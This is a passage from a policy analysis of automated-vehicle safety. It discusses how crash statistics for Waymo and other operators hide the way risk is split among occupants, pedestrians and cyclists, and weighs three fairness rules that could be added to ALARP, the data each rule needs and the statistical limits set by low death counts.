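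In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured part of this effect using crash reports from all American operators. Among the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles injured someone, compared with 28% of those involving driverless vehicles. The figure for driverless vehicles with people inside was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer violent crashes, but it doesn't measure the risk to passengers.

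The companies also write the crash reports. Jang had a language model classify them and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. Those records indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes the misses to the way the companies describe events. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of narrative to judge who struck whom.

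Crash totals also don't show how a car divided risk between people in an emergency. American investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Such a crash adds one to the pedestrian count whether the car had no alternative or could have steered away at some risk to a passenger. Two fleets could have identical totals even if one always braked in its lane and the other swerved whenever that would protect a pedestrian. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the sensor logs and a reconstruction of the possible manoeuvres.

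The totals may miss some transferred risk. Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo swerved around a pedestrian, and the driver behind it then swerved and hit a cyclist, the comparison would leave out the cyclist.

Even basic crash rates are unavailable for companies other than Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Waymo's good record is therefore no evidence that a competitor divides risk among road users as well as Waymo does.

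### Three rules that could be added to ALARP

ALARP compares the cost of a measure with the total harm it prevents, so, like a positive risk balance, it ignores how the remaining risk is divided among road users. A regulator could correct this by setting a rule for how risk may be divided among groups, then requiring every reasonably practicable improvement that the rule allows. The result would depend heavily on which rule the regulator picks, as the invented policies show.

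**No group may be made worse off.** According to Koopman and Widen, the expert report to the European Commission recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls. This rule excludes X and Z and leaves Y. It is simple, and it gives every group a reason to accept automation. But it treats the current division of risk as a fair starting point, although nobody chose it. It also rejects Z because of one additional cyclist death, even though Z has 14 fewer pedestrian deaths than Y and slightly fewer deaths in total.

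The result also depends on how finely the regulator divides people into groups. Koopman and Widen want attention paid to road workers, children, disabled people, people with darker skin and people in distinctive ethnic clothing. With enough categories, almost any change will make some group slightly less safe. A workable rule therefore needs a fixed list of groups and a small tolerance for increases in risk. Principle 6 of Britain's draft Statement forbids a "disproportionate" increase in risk for any group, but it doesn't list the groups or set a tolerance.

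**The most endangered group has priority.** The same European report also suggested that automated vehicles should help to correct existing inequalities in risk. To apply this, a regulator must decide how to measure danger. Suppose that in a year occupants travel 50 billion miles at an average of 25 mph, pedestrians walk 1 billion miles at 3 mph, and cyclists ride 400 million miles at 10 mph. With human drivers, their risks are

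| Measure | Occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Policy that best protects the group most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 100 | 40 | 10 | X |
| Deaths per billion miles travelled | 2 | 40 | 25 | Z |
| Deaths per billion hours travelled | 50 | 120 | 250 | Y |

Each measure ranks a different group as the most endangered and so leads to a different policy. Deaths per hour seems the fairest of the three because it compares people over equal time near traffic, whereas deaths per distance makes slow travel look dangerous. Giving the most endangered group absolute priority would also be extreme, since it would mean saving one cyclist no matter how many occupants died as a result. Giving that group extra weight would avoid this, but somebody would have to choose the weight.

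**Each group's risk must match the danger it brings to traffic.** The Highway Code similarly gives the greatest responsibility to people in charge of the most dangerous vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists kill very few other people, so they should bear little of the risk. In the example, they suffer a third of the deaths with human drivers. Their share rises to half under X and 42% under Y, but falls to 31% under Z, so Z is the best match.

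Applied alone, this rule can favour a policy that kills more people and saves no one. If a policy killed 90 occupants instead of X's 50 and saved nobody else, pedestrians and cyclists would make up only 36% of the deaths. That policy would match better than X even though it killed 40 more people. The rule should therefore only help to choose between policies with similar total deaths. It also treats motorcyclists differently from how the priority rule does. Motorcyclists are among the people most likely to die on the road, but a motorcycle is more dangerous to others than a bicycle, so a motorcyclist would have a weaker claim to protection than a cyclist at equal risk.

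### What data each rule needs

The rule against making any group worse off needs the least data. A regulator must know how often human drivers and automated vehicles injure each group per mile driven on the same streets. Waymo's figures nearly provide this for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not for smaller groups. Crash counts by type of road user don't distinguish wheelchair users or road workers from other pedestrians.

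For the priority rule, the regulator must also know how far or how long each group travels. Vehicle mileage can't replace this information, because if people in a district stopped cycling out of fear of the cars, cyclist injuries per vehicle mile would fall even if the remaining cyclists were in more danger.

Checking whether the risk each road user bears matches the danger they pose to others requires records of who injured whom, including crashes that a vehicle helped to cause without being hit itself. Legal fault would be a poor guide. Koopman and Widen describe an imaginary robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, though the robotaxis are never blamed. They want companies to have lower crash rates than human drivers, both overall and for crashes in which the company's vehicle is at fault.

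### How few deaths limit the tests

In Great Britain in 2019, 470 of the 1,752 people killed on the roads were pedestrians and 100 were cyclists. That is roughly one pedestrian death for every 750 million miles driven and one cyclist death for every 3.5 billion. An automated fleet that killed no cyclists would have to drive about 10 billion miles, nearly 40 times Waymo's total, before a regulator could be 95% confident that its cyclist death rate was lower than that of human drivers. For pedestrian deaths, a fleet that killed no pedestrians would need a little over 2 billion miles.

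Software updates make this check harder. Waymo combines results from many versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each. An update that made its cars slightly worse at detecting cyclists could go unnoticed among years of good results. Koopman and Widen also warn that one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet, which a forecast that treats failures as independent would not predict.

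A regulator can get an answer sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths, though a policy that prevents many minor injuries won't necessarily prevent deaths in the same proportion. The wait depends on how large an increase in risk the regulator wants to rule out. If a fleet injures cyclists exactly as often as human drivers do, at Waymo's benchmark rate, the regulator could typically rule out a doubling of the risk after about 33 million miles and eight crashes. Ruling out a 20% increase would take about 480 million miles and 115 crashes.

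With so few crashes, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The IIHS result for cyclists is compatible with both a large fall and a large rise, so neither Waymo nor a regulator could use those data alone to prove whether cyclists were worse off. ALARP normally puts the burden on the duty-holder. Applying that rule strictly to every small group of road users would keep all new fleets off the road, because a company can collect the evidence only by driving. It would be more practical for a regulator to require a company to rule out a doubling of each group's injuries early on, and to narrow the permitted margin as the fleet covers more miles.
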